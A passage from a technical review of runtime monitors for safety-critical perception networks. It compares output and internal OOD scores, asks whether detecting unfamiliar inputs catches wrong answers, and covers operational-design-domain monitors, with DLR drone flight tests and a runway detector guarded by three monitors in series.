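Output scores varied less between architectures than most internal scores did. In Yang and colleagues' five settings, the AUROC of the maximum logit ranged from 0.772 to 0.852, while that of the plain Mahalanobis distance, an internal score, ranged from 0.636 to 0.879. The normalised Mahalanobis distance, also an internal score, was about as steady as the maximum logit and had a higher AUROC in every setting.

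This steadiness may not extend to changes in training. Krumpl and colleagues found that scores based on distances or feature statistics generally held up better than output scores across the training methods they tested, and they recommend them for networks trained in unusual ways. GEN, an output score, was an exception because its performance hardly declined on the most accurate networks.

Output monitors are easier to install than monitors that read hidden layers. An engineer can apply a softmax or energy score to a classifier from a supplier who provides the logits but not the hidden layers or the training images. After the classifier is retrained, the engineer has to set the threshold again but does not have to record new activations for the whole training set.

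Monitors that read internal representations can take slightly longer or much longer to run than output monitors. Yang and colleagues measured less than 0.001 milliseconds per image for softmax or energy, about 0.01 for the Mahalanobis distance, and 0.34 for nearest neighbours with 1% of the training features. Pasarkar and Dieng, using the same model of graphics card, measured 0.59 milliseconds for running ResNet-50 with GEN and 64.66 with the normalised relative Mahalanobis distance. Much of the gap between the two Mahalanobis figures probably comes from the implementation.

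An engineer who already has an output monitor and access to the last hidden layer can add a check on the residual with little extra memory or computation. For ResNet-50, CORE stores about 8 MB of class directions and computes two extra dot products per image.

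## Does an unfamiliar input mean a wrong answer?

Most internal monitors measure how unfamiliar an input is to the network, and researchers usually test them on images from other datasets. Measuring unfamiliarity helps catch errors only if the network tends to get unfamiliar inputs wrong. But a network can get a familiar input wrong, in which case the monitor accepts the error, or get an unfamiliar input right, in which case the monitor rejects a correct answer.

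### A perfect detector of unfamiliar images

The photographs that Guérin and colleagues brightened in steps illustrate both failures. Their classifier labeled 93.7% of the originals correctly, and its accuracy fell gradually as the brightness rose. Suppose a monitor could distinguish brightened photographs from originals perfectly and received 1,000 of each. It would reject every brightened photograph and accept every original, including the 63 that the classifier got wrong.

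| Brightness factor | Classifier's accuracy | Share of all errors caught | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 62% |

At the mildest level, four out of five alarms would be false. Engineers could count only the brightest photographs as out-of-distribution (OOD), but the monitor would then miss every error at the lower levels. With 1,000 photographs at each of the four levels, including the originals, it would catch only 621 of the 1,328 errors.

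Guérin and colleagues mention that the boundary could be drawn unambiguously by calling a set of images OOD if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. This definition could help engineers notice a system's performance declining over time. But it applies to a whole set of images, so a monitor cannot use it to select which answers to reject.

The researchers then ran the same test on a larger scale. They took existing networks of two designs, already trained on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains images of house numbers. They paired each dataset with nine kinds of unfamiliar image. Three came from new classes, three were ordinary test images that had been brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three were adversarial images, altered slightly to make the network fail. This gave 27 OOD datasets and, with two networks for each, 54 scenarios. Because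 the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector.

On new classes, the perfect detector missed a median of more than 7% of the network's errors. Every alarm it raised on a new class necessarily flagged an actual error. On the other two kinds of shift, it missed more errors and rejected many correct answers.

Even the figure for new classes may be optimistic, because it comes from tests in which unfamiliar images are common. When they are rarer, familiar images account for a larger share of the errors. Suppose a classifier with 93.7% accuracy on familiar images processes 10,000 images, of which only 100 show new classes. It gets all 100 of those wrong, along with about 624 of the rest, so a perfect OOD detector would catch about 14% of its errors.

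Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors: the Mahalanobis distance, the box monitor by Henzinger and colleagues, and softmax and energy, each with and without ReAct, which clips the activations. They ranked the monitors once on detecting unfamiliar images and once on detecting errors, and the rankings differed. The box monitor caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of unfamiliar images. ReAct's benefit was clearer for detecting errors. The box monitor needs no threshold, but for the others the researchers used the threshold that gave the best balance of precision and recall on the test. The results therefore show what those monitors could achieve with an ideal threshold, which an engineer would not know in advance.

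### Leaving the network's mistakes out of the monitor

A monitor meant to catch errors should not be built from images the network misclassified, because it would then treat those mistakes as normal. Cheng and colleagues and Henzinger and colleagues had already built their monitors only from correctly classified images. Guérin and colleagues measured the effect of doing so, using a simple box monitor with one box per class. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and they found that such images often lay far from the rest of their class, so a single one can greatly enlarge a box.

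| Images used to build the boxes | Mean recall of errors | Mean precision |
|---|---|---|
| All training images | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Correctly classified images only | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The gain in recall was small but consistent across the 54 scenarios. Precision looks unchanged after rounding, but it was slightly worse in a statistical test. If recall rises while precision stays the same, false alarms must rise too, so the researchers are not quite right to conclude that the monitor catches more errors without rejecting more correct answers. These averages imply that for every 100 errors, the monitor catches about two more and rejects about one more correct answer, which is still a good trade because the change adds almost no overhead.

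### Which unfamiliar inputs should a monitor reject?

Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should raise an alarm when only the appearance of an input changes. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that counting such inputs as out-of-distribution contradicts a basic goal of machine learning, generalising beyond the training data. On this view, a runway detector should learn to cope with haze, and a monitor should raise alarms only for new content. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) counters that a change in appearance can make the task itself ill-posed even when the labels stay the same, in which case the right response is to discard the prediction.

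New content is also a vague category. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) points out that a sketch of a familiar animal and a photograph of an unseen breed might each count as a semantic shift, depending on the perspective and the level of detail. Long et al. (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a benchmark of images that differ from the training data by gradually increasing amounts. Most monitors performed considerably better as the content differed more from the training data, and some also treated large changes in appearance as OOD.

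Monitors cannot easily accept changes in appearance while rejecting new content. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested seven monitors on images from new classes and on ImageNet photographs with changed appearance. All seven rated many of the altered photographs, including some that the network had classified correctly, as more suspicious than images from new classes. A threshold strict enough to reject most of the new classes therefore also rejected many correct answers. Newer methods did not wrongly reject significantly fewer answers than older methods on unaltered ImageNet images, and they did significantly worse on altered ones.

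Judging each input by whether the network answers correctly avoids having to decide what counts as new content. According to *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024), Averly and Chao proposed identifying the inputs that a particular deployed model fails to predict correctly, whether the content or the appearance has changed. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) offers a looser version, in which a monitor looks for inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". The words "does not want to" leave room for a policy decision. For example, an airline might want to reject images from unapproved airports even if the runway detector handles them well.

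### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, raise a more fundamental objection to OOD detection. They argue that training a classifier only on ordinary data does not require it to learn what distinguishes that data from everything else. Its features can show whether an input produces unusual activations, and its logits can show whether the classification is uncertain, but neither establishes whether the input came from a different distribution. The experiments appear in the extended version of the paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

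In one experiment, researchers trained a network that recognised airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. A network can separate these three classes without learning how a cat differs from a dog. When the researchers gave it photographs of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats' in a two-dimensional plot. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

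A distance score can miss differences between features, so this result alone does not prove that the features contain no information about dogs. To estimate how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues used an "oracle" on networks trained on ImageNet. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on labelled features from both ordinary and unfamiliar inputs, then tested on examples it had not seen. A real monitor has no labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs in advance, so they treat the oracle's AUROC as an estimate of the best any feature-based monitor could achieve. They call the difference between that AUROC and 1 "irreducible error".

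On images from new classes that resemble ImageNet's, even the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups. The shortfall shrank slowly with larger networks and more training data, and was still over 5 percentage points for ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer trained on internet-scale data.

Calling this shortfall "irreducible" is too strong, because other monitors could do better than the oracle. The oracle is a linear classifier, so it can miss a difference that a curved boundary would capture. It also reads only the last hidden layer, and Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers sometimes separate unfamiliar images better. It is still a useful estimate for one layer of one network.

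The researchers also tested how much irrelevant features harm the Mahalanobis distance. They found the main directions of variation in the combined ordinary and unfamiliar features, then kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever number worked best. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but they needed the unfamiliar images to make the choice. With a small vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped detect one set of new classes made the monitor worse at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals.

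Output scores, by contrast, reflect how sure the network is of its label, which can be a poor guide to whether an image is unfamiliar. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network is unsure which label to give them. Output scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The network can also be confident about things it has never seen. On one class of unfamiliar images, striped textures, every output score performed at about chance level. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar datasets, a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones.

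### Attempts to teach the difference

Li and colleagues tested several remedies, including outlier exposure, in which engineers add unfamiliar images to the training data and teach the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for them. This improved detection on most of the datasets of new classes, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. That is a poor trade-off for a system that needs correct answers, because the network makes errors on inputs it would otherwise have classified correctly.

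Adding an "anything else" class worked only for things that resembled the class's training examples. The researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Ensembles and similar methods look for unfamiliar inputs by measuring how much several versions of a network disagree. These versions become more alike as the amount of ordinary training data grows, so the methods become less useful for this purpose. With unlimited ordinary data, the disagreement would disappear, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

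The probability of an input under the ordinary distribution does not determine how likely the input is to come from another one. This limits generative models, which seem a more direct solution because they learn the distribution of the inputs themselves. Li and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. Ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. A monitor that uses the exact ordinary distribution and flags improbable values has an AUROC of about 0.86. If it instead used a badly wrong model with a mean far below 0, it would rank larger values as less probable, and its AUROC would be about 0.92.

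The wrong model scores higher here only because the unfamiliar inputs happen to lie on the right side. If their mean were −2, its AUROC would fall to about 0.08, while the exact model's would still be 0.86. The best score therefore depends on the shift, but engineers who do not know the shift have a reason to prefer an accurate model of ordinary data.

Real generative models can fail more severely. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, and scored each image by the model's error. This method detected photographs of plants and animals reasonably well but failed on textures, partly because the model could often reconstruct textures it had never trained on. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also criticizes classifiers and relying on an input's probability, but it uses several statistics from a diffusion model to identify what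 kind of shift has occurred. This proved much harder than detecting a shift.

### How far the argument limits error detection

The argument by Li and colleagues is about whether an input belongs to the training distribution. For new classes, this is the same as whether the answer is wrong, because a classifier with no label for dogs will misclassify every dog. If a dog produces exactly the same features as a cat, no monitor that reads only those features can reject the dog without also rejecting the cat. The limitation therefore applies fully to detecting errors on new classes.

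When only the appearance changes, overlapping features can be a good sign. Suppose light haze leaves the last-layer features of a runway image exactly as they would be on a clear day. The detector draws the same box, and the runway is in the same place, so the answer is as good as without the haze. A monitor that doesn't flag the haze does badly as an OOD detector but misses no additional errors. Identical features are a problem for error detection only when the correct answers differ, as when fog hides a pedestrian and the activations match those for an empty road.

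The objection to output scores is also much weaker when the goal is to detect wrong answers. A photograph with several objects is not OOD, but the network may well choose a label that the test counts as wrong, so low confidence is a useful warning. This helps explain why Krumpl and colleagues found softmax much better than nearest neighbours or GRAM at detecting misclassified images. Confident mistakes on striped textures remain a problem for both OOD detection and misclassification detection.

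Training a monitor on known errors does not remove the limitation for new classes. Suppose that all the animals in one region of a network's feature space are cats, and the network labels 95% of them correctly. An error predictor will learn that answers in this region have a 5% chance of error. If dogs then start to appear there as often as cats, more than half of the answers will be wrong, but the predictor will still estimate 5%. Engineers could correct the estimate only by collecting labelled examples of dogs or using information from outside those features.

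Some researchers have responded to the weaknesses of OOD detection by using the same detectors for a different purpose. The position paper *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* proposes using them to detect subtle changes in appearance that reduce a network's accuracy. It argues that a network can predict reliably only on inputs that its training distribution supports, and that OOD detectors measure this support. In a case study on outlining polyps in medical images, this use reduced the expected lifetime cost per patient by more than 40%. The argument does not cover errors on familiar inputs, because support in the training data is necessary for reliable predictions but does not guarantee them.

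Detecting failures instead of unfamiliar inputs is still difficult. *TrustLoRA* (2025) defines failure detection as accepting only correctly classified inputs from known classes, and notes that earlier work on rejecting predictions left out the changes in appearance that a deployed system will encounter. These changes also make known classes harder to distinguish from new ones.

Valentin and colleagues instead check whether the features that the runway model relies on are active. They aim to catch images that look valid and produce a confident answer even though those features are inactive. This check does not require examples of unfamiliar images or a general measure of distance. It would miss some new objects, such as a dog that activates all the features on which the label "cat" depends.

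### Missing information or a poor detector?

A low AUROC can mean that the features lack the necessary information, that the monitor fails to use it, or that the test itself is faulty. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a faulty test while auditing a monitor for scanned documents. The test counted memos as unfamiliar, but the monitor correctly treated them as familiar, because the network had trained on memos and the monitor's record of normal data included them. The monitor rated memos as more normal than other documents and so received an AUROC of 0.326. When Balachandran removed memos from the training data and refitted the monitor, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

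Balachandran responds directly to Li and colleagues and presents the two findings as complementary, since engineers can correct this kind of fault by changing the test. But in 19 settings without the fault, no monitor built only from ordinary data matched a linear classifier given labelled examples. The classifier used the audited monitor's record of how a network's features change when the monitor switches off random parts of the network, and it could separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. The information was therefore present in these settings, and the main obstacle was finding it without labelled examples. This supports Li and colleagues' finding about choosing directions more than their claim that the features overlap.

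In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) found less information in networks that predict properties of crystals, such as refractive index. These networks output a number, so their training doesn't require them to sort materials into classes. The researchers divided materials by chemistry or crystal structure, for example into carbides and everything else, then trained each network on the larger group and treated the smaller one as unfamiliar. Across 264 combinations of task, network and division, the mean AUROCs of 15 monitors ranged from 0.496 to 0.531. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples from both groups averaged only 0.543 and exceeded 0.55 in 16% of the combinations.

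Yu and colleagues use this classifier to decide whether to improve the monitor or the network. If the classifier succeeds where the monitors fail, a better monitor could help. If it also fails, the network needs to learn different features. However, the diagnosis can depend on whether the classifier is compared with the average monitor or the best one. Two of the five prediction tasks appeared to need better monitors only in the comparison with the average.

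In 111 of the 264 combinations (42%), the network's average error was no higher on the unfamiliar materials than on the familiar ones. There would have been little reason to reject those unfamiliar materials, even if a monitor had recognised them perfectly. In the other 153 combinations, monitors based on distance or density tended to separate unfamiliar from familiar materials better when the difference in error was larger.

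When Yu and colleagues withheld the predictions that the monitors scored as most suspicious, they removed large errors somewhat more often than by withholding predictions at random. Depending on the monitor, this gave 14% to 37% of the improvement that would come from withholding the worst predictions first. Monitors that could barely recognise unfamiliar materials were still of some use for finding bad predictions, although they left most unflagged.

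## How is an operational design domain checked at run time?

A monitor for the operational design domain (ODD) checks the conditions in which the network is running, whereas internal and output monitors look for signs of trouble in the network's internal values and outputs. If engineers designed a detector for altitudes between 20 and 50 metres, the ODD monitor reads the altitude and raises an alarm at 51 metres, whatever the detector outputs.

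### Conditions for a vehicle and for a component

The concept of an operational design domain comes from driving automation. SAE J3016, a standard that defines terms for automated vehicles, defines it as the operating conditions in which a driving system or one of its features is designed to work. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) quotes the 2018 definition, which includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. A motorway system, for example, might need a divided road without pedestrians.

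The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted the operational design domain (ODD) for machine-learning components. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2024 edition of EASA's guidance. EASA gives the whole system an operational domain (OD) and each machine-learning component its own ODD, which may be narrower. For example, an aircraft may fly safely at a height that is too great for its camera to make out a person on the ground.

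EASA's definition covers the distribution of each parameter as well as its range, and it allows the range of one parameter to depend on another. A distribution is harder to check than a range. A whole flight at 21 metres stays within a range of 20 to 50 metres, but it departs from the training distribution if the training flights were mostly near 40 metres. Checking each reading against the range would miss this, so a monitor would have to compare many readings over time or treat rare values as suspicious.

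An ODD alarm means that the system has left the conditions its designers planned for, not necessarily that it has failed. Dario and colleagues point out that performance may drop outside the domain without creating a safety problem.

### Turning conditions into rules

Several standards give engineers a common vocabulary for these conditions. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) cites the British PAS 1883 (2020) and ISO 34503 (2023). The standards association ASAM has also developed OpenODD, a machine-readable format.

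An operational design domain has to list conditions and describe how they interact. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) calls the list of parameters and their ranges the taxonomy, and the relations between parameters the ontology. For example, a car's minimum turning radius depends on its speed.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance chose the parameters for a car that parks itself by working backwards from possible accidents:

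1. They listed the abilities the car needs, such as detecting an obstacle, and the conditions on which each ability depends, such as lighting and weather.
2. They took a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and built a fault tree, which is a diagram of the combinations of events that could cause it.
3. They turned the operating conditions behind those events into measurable attributes.
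4. They gave each attribute a unit and numerical boundaries.

| Condition | Measured as | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | centimetres per hour | light below 0.25, moderate from 0.25, heavy from 0.77 |
| Fog | visibility in metres | five levels, the worst below 60 |
| Snow | kilometres at which a light is visible | light from 1, moderate from 0.5 to 1, heavy below 0.5 |
| Speed | kilometres per hour | low below 31, medium from 31 to 60, high above 60 |

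The domain then permits some categories and excludes others. If *s*_k is the sensor reading for condition *k*, and *l*_k and *u*_k are its limits, the monitor is

*m* = 0 if *l*_k ≤ *s*_k ≤ *u*_k for every *k*, and *m* = 1 otherwise.

A limit can depend on another reading. For example, engineers could allow 50 kilometres an hour in dry weather but only 30 in heavy rain.

The monitor's readings should come from sensors other than the one the network uses. If dirt on the camera lens darkens the image, a monitor that estimates conditions from that image may fail along with the network. The dirt does not affect a satellite receiver or a speed sensor.

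### Flight tests at the German Aerospace Center

Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built an ODD monitor for a future air taxi that must not land while anyone is on the landing pad. They used a six-rotor drone in place of the air taxi. Its camera sends images to YOLOv7-tiny, a small object detector that draws a box around each person. The researchers set separate limits for the aircraft and the detector.

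| Condition | Whole aircraft (OD) | Person detector (ODD) |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° |
| Area | Cochstedt airfield | four partly overlapping zones on the airfield |

The detector's limits come from the available training data and engineering judgement. A person covers fewer pixels from higher up, speed can blur the image, and a tilted camera changes how people look. The area matters because the airfield has a fairly uniform background, while the land beyond it has trees, streets, cars and houses.

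The drone carried two flight controllers, one to fly it and one to supply the monitor with position, velocity and orientation. RTLola, a framework for checking streams of data, compared the altitude, speed and camera angle with their limits. The monitor calculated height above ground by subtracting the terrain height on a stored map from the satellite-positioning altitude, so an error in the map would cause an equal error in the calculated height.

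The geofence check reported whether the drone was inside its zone, near the edge or outside. The monitor also checked that the drone stayed in a corridor around its planned route and reached each waypoint in time. In one flight, it reported that the drone had taken too long to reach Waypoint 4. A final switch treated the detector's boxes as trustworthy only if both the ODD monitor and a separate input monitor accepted the situation.

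The team made 12 flights in October 2022, with mannequins in place of people, and recorded 6,993 images. Six flights broke at least one of the detector's limits, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They labelled 587 randomly chosen images, which contained 684 objects. The figures below describe only the detector. Precision is the share of its boxes that matched a mannequin, and recall is the share of mannequins it found.

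| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Inside the ODD only | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The detector worked much better inside its domain. But many of the other images came from far outside it, so the result does not show that 50 metres is the right limit. The detector might have done just as well at 55. Torens and colleagues do not report how many correct detections the filter removed, so its effect on availability is unknown. They applied the filter to recorded images and had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot.

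### Checking simple properties of the image

The twelfth flight kept to the limits on altitude, speed and camera angle, but the team had covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape. No check on the drone's position or movement could detect this. The input monitor instead calculates four properties of each image, all scaled from 0 to 1:

- Brightness is the average grey value.
- Saturation is the average strength of the colours.
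- Entropy measures how varied the grey values are, as a substitute for contrast.
- The edge score is the share of pixels that stand out after a filter has picked out abrupt changes.

If *p*(*i*) is the share of pixels with grey value *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*i*) log₂ *p*(*i*).

With 256 possible grey values, *H* can reach 8, so the monitor divides it by 8. An image that is a single shade of grey scores 0, and one that is half black and half white scores 0.125.

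For each property, the researchers fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to the values in the training images. The monitor rejects extreme values, where there was little training data. Suppose brightness averaged 0.5 in training, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Rejecting the most extreme 1% would leave an accepted range of about 0.37 to 0.63. The monitor can reject an image if any one property is extreme, or it can combine all four properties in a Mahalanobis distance.

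In the tape test, the edge score was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so any threshold between those values would have separated the two groups. The other three properties hardly differed. They depend on the pixels' values, not their positions, and blur mostly mixes neighbouring pixels. Three layers of tape is a severe fault, though, so the test does not show how mild a blur the monitor could detect.

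This kind of monitor needs neither the network nor any labels, but four averages reveal little about what an image contains. A person seen from 40 metres up covers so few pixels that they barely change any of the four values. The beta distribution may also fit the training data badly. If half the training images showed pale concrete and half showed dark grass, the distribution of their brightness would have two peaks. A beta distribution cannot fit two such peaks, so the monitor could accept values between them that never occurred in training.

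### Why engineers use explicit rules

A pilot who sees an altitude alarm knows what caused it and what to do about it. An engineer can test the rule just below and just above each limit and be sure nothing unexpected happens in between. Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify monitors of this kind. A threshold on the Mahalanobis distance of 2,048 features is just as precise, but nobody can tell from reading it which images it will reject.

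The rules also do not depend on the network, so a confident wrong answer from the network cannot affect them. Engineers can retrain the network without rebuilding the monitor, although they may need to reconsider the limits if the new version can handle different conditions.

Many of the measured conditions change gradually, so a monitor can give a warning before the system leaves its domain. If the warning line is at 45 metres and the limit is 50, the pilot of a drone climbing at 2 metres a second gets 2.5 seconds' notice. Torens and colleagues suggest using several warning levels.

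### Conditions that the rules miss

An ODD monitor can check only the conditions it has readings for. The DLR drone's operational domain requires daylight and good weather, but its ODD monitor measures neither. Dario and colleagues could check only the aircraft's position and orientation against the landing cone, because the runway images came without weather data.

Measuring some conditions requires another perception system. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) makes a safety argument for automated cars that depends on the car classifying current conditions correctly, recognising when they fall outside the ODD, and then manoeuvring to minimise risk. Heavy snowfall is one of its examples. If the snow detector misses too many snowfalls, the monitor will fail even though its rule is correct, and the engineers may have to narrow the ODD or change the sensors.

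If the snow detector is a neural network, it too works only under certain conditions. Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their method because such a detector would need its own ODD.

Other conditions are hard to write down. Dario and colleagues observe that engineers often use machine learning because they cannot specify the task completely. Engineers can easily list altitude and rainfall, but they could not list every way a person can look from above, including lying down, under an umbrella or carrying a ladder. According to the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, the ODD of a complex system is often incompletely formalised and exists only implicitly in the data that engineers have collected.

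Even if the domain were completely specified and perfectly measured, an ODD monitor would not detect errors that occur inside it. The DLR detector missed 13% of the mannequins in images that met every limit. An ODD monitor would have accepted all of those images, and stricter limits would help only if the misses were concentrated near the edges of the domain.

### Learning the domain from data

If engineers cannot write down all the limits, they can try to derive them from records of the system in use. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran simulations of their parking system and trained a decision tree on the results. A decision tree repeatedly splits the records at thresholds, such as a certain speed, which produces rules a person can read.

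Two of the published rules contradict each other. For the same ranges of lighting, visibility and sun angle, one rule places every speed above 43.79 kilometres an hour outside the domain, while the other accepts speeds above 56.64 kilometres an hour as long as the rain does not exceed 1.84 centimetres an hour, more than twice the threshold for heavy rain. Learned rules therefore need human review before anyone relies on them. A reviewer can find this kind of mistake by reading the rules, which would be much harder with a boundary in a network's feature space.

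Christensen and colleagues use recorded operating conditions directly. Each record *x*_i, such as a combination of altitude, speed and distance to another aircraft, gives nearby conditions *x* an affinity between 0 and 1:

α_i(*x*) = exp(−½ (*x* − *x*_i)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (*x* − *x*_i)).

The matrix Σ_i sets how far the influence of the record reaches. The method makes this reach wide where records are close together and narrow around isolated ones. It then combines the affinities from all *N* records:

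α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α_1(*x*)) × … × (1 − α_N(*x*)).

If a condition has affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 with two records and none with the others, its total affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition counts as inside the domain if this total reaches a threshold. When engineers know that certain conditions lie outside the domain, the method narrows the reach of the most influential records until the affinity of those conditions is low enough.

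The researchers tested their method on data for two collision-avoidance systems, one that tells an aircraft to climb or descend and one that tells it to turn. In one experiment, they removed a region from the data for the vertical system and compared the method with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the remaining records. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of test conditions from the removed region, while the learned domain accepted 4.2%. The learned domain's rate fell to 0.55% when the researchers supplied records from that region as examples to exclude.

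The learned domain was also very conservative. When the researchers compared it with each system's known domain, over 99% of the conditions it accepted were valid, but it rejected 41% of the valid conditions for the vertical system and 54% for the horizontal one. They had set the threshold to exclude no more than 10%. That limit applies when new conditions occur with the same frequencies as in the recordings, but many of the test conditions came from parts of the domain that the recordings did not cover.

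Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds where data are dense rather than where operation is safe. Dangerous conditions that pilots often flew in would become part of the domain, and safe conditions that nobody recorded would be left out. A domain learned this way is close to an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector for sensor readings. It can reveal gaps in a written specification, but people still have to decide where the system ought to operate.

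### Relating the specified domain to images

An ODD usually describes the world, but the network receives only images. Dario and colleagues describe how Cappi and colleagues translated the runway detector's domain into properties of the image, partly by calculating how the runway should appear from a given position. For a camera pointing at the runway, the runway's width in pixels is roughly *fW*/*d*, where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *W* the runway's actual width and *d* its distance from the camera. With an invented focal length of 1,000 pixels, a runway 45 metres wide would appear about 8 pixels wide at 3 nautical miles and 304 at 0.08 nautical miles.

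Engineers can use such ranges to check whether a set of labelled images covers the domain. They are less useful in flight, because measuring the runway's width in a new image requires finding the runway, which is the detector's task.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, considered how the boundary of an OOD detector should relate to the specified domain. Let *A* be the set of inputs that the detector accepts, *H* the domain that people have specified, and *C* the inputs on which the network is certain. They require that

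*A* ⊆ *H* and *A* ⊆ *C*.

The detector must therefore reject any input that is outside the domain or about which the network is uncertain. Engineers can test these two requirements separately. They also need evidence that the network's error rate on accepted inputs is below a set limit.

A detector built only from training data can easily break the first requirement. For example, one built from the full LARD training set would learn to accept runway images from outside the approach cone. Cheng, Wu and colleagues suggest testing the second requirement by making small random changes to an input and running the network on each version, because the network's own confidence can be too high. Engineers would also have to check that the answers are correct, since a stable answer can still be wrong.

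Either requirement is hard to prove for every possible image, so the researchers propose statistical tests on samples. Suppose engineers independently sample 299 images from those a camera records outside the domain, and the detector rejects them all. They can be 95% confident that it would accept fewer than 1% of such images, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Consecutive frames from one snowy drive would provide much weaker evidence because they are not independent.

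These tests need data from outside the domain, which companies may have little reason to collect. One solution in the paper is to release the sensors first in a driver-assistance feature, which people will use in all sorts of conditions, and to introduce automated driving with a restricted domain later.

Neither requirement limits false alarms. A detector that rejected every image would satisfy both of them, so engineers need a separate target for availability.

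Some domains have boundaries that cannot be seen in an image. For example, a car may be allowed to drive itself only in Munich, but an image-based detector is unlikely to distinguish Munich from other German cities. Cheng, Wu and colleagues conclude that engineers should define the domain by attributes that can be analysed, such as the weather or the features of pedestrians. But a geofence like the one on the DLR drone could easily check the location. It may be better to divide the domain, using rules for what other sensors can measure and a detector for how the image looks.

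### Combining conditions with the network's uncertainty

A monitor can also use the current conditions to interpret a warning from the network. Suppose that a detector is wrong on 2% of images in clear weather and 20% in heavy rain. Suppose also that repeated runs with dropout disagree on 60% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, whatever the weather. If the runs agree, Bayes' theorem gives these probabilities of error:

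clear weather: (0.02 × 0.4) / (0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.9) ≈ 0.9%

heavy rain: (0.20 × 0.4) / (0.20 × 0.4 + 0.80 × 0.9) = 10%

The network's confidence is the same in both cases, but its answer is about 11 times as likely to be wrong in the rain. A simple ODD rule could only accept or reject all answers given in heavy rain, whereas this calculation can still distinguish between those answers.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance combine more kinds of evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which variables depend on which. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables it depends on. They derive the network's structure from the fault tree for their parking system, then add test results, the completeness of the training data and the uncertainty from dropout sampling. While the car runs, the software enters the current weather, lighting and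 speed into the network and calculates how far the evidence for the detector's safety can be trusted under those conditions.

The result depends heavily on the probabilities in the tables, which experts supply at first and simulations or operating data can later improve. The measure of completeness is also crude. It divides the number of times relevant scenarios appear in the dataset by the total number of samples, so a dataset with thousands of rainy scenes and no fog could score well. The software is a proof of concept, and its low confidence scores have not yet been shown to coincide with the detector's errors.

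## What happens when the three kinds of monitor guard one system?

The simplest way to combine monitors is to reject an answer if any of them raises an alarm. Dario and colleagues did this for their runway detector with an operational-design-domain (ODD) monitor, an input monitor and a box monitor. They published results for each monitor alone and for every combination, so readers can work out what each one adds.

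### Three monitors in series

The researchers removed the 36% of LARD training images that lay outside the approach cone. They then trained the detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 images of five other runways. They split the data by runway because images of the same runway look very alike, and a random split would have put near-copies of the training images into the validation set.

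In operation, each image goes through four steps:

1. The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and its roll, pitch and yaw with the limits of the approach cone. An aircraft would get these values from satellite positioning and inertial sensors, but in the experiment they came with the dataset.
2. The input monitor calculates the same four image properties as the drone monitor by Torens and colleagues, and rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images.
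3. The detector looks for the runway.
4. The box monitor checks the logits of each detected runway against boxes built from the detector's correct answers on training images.

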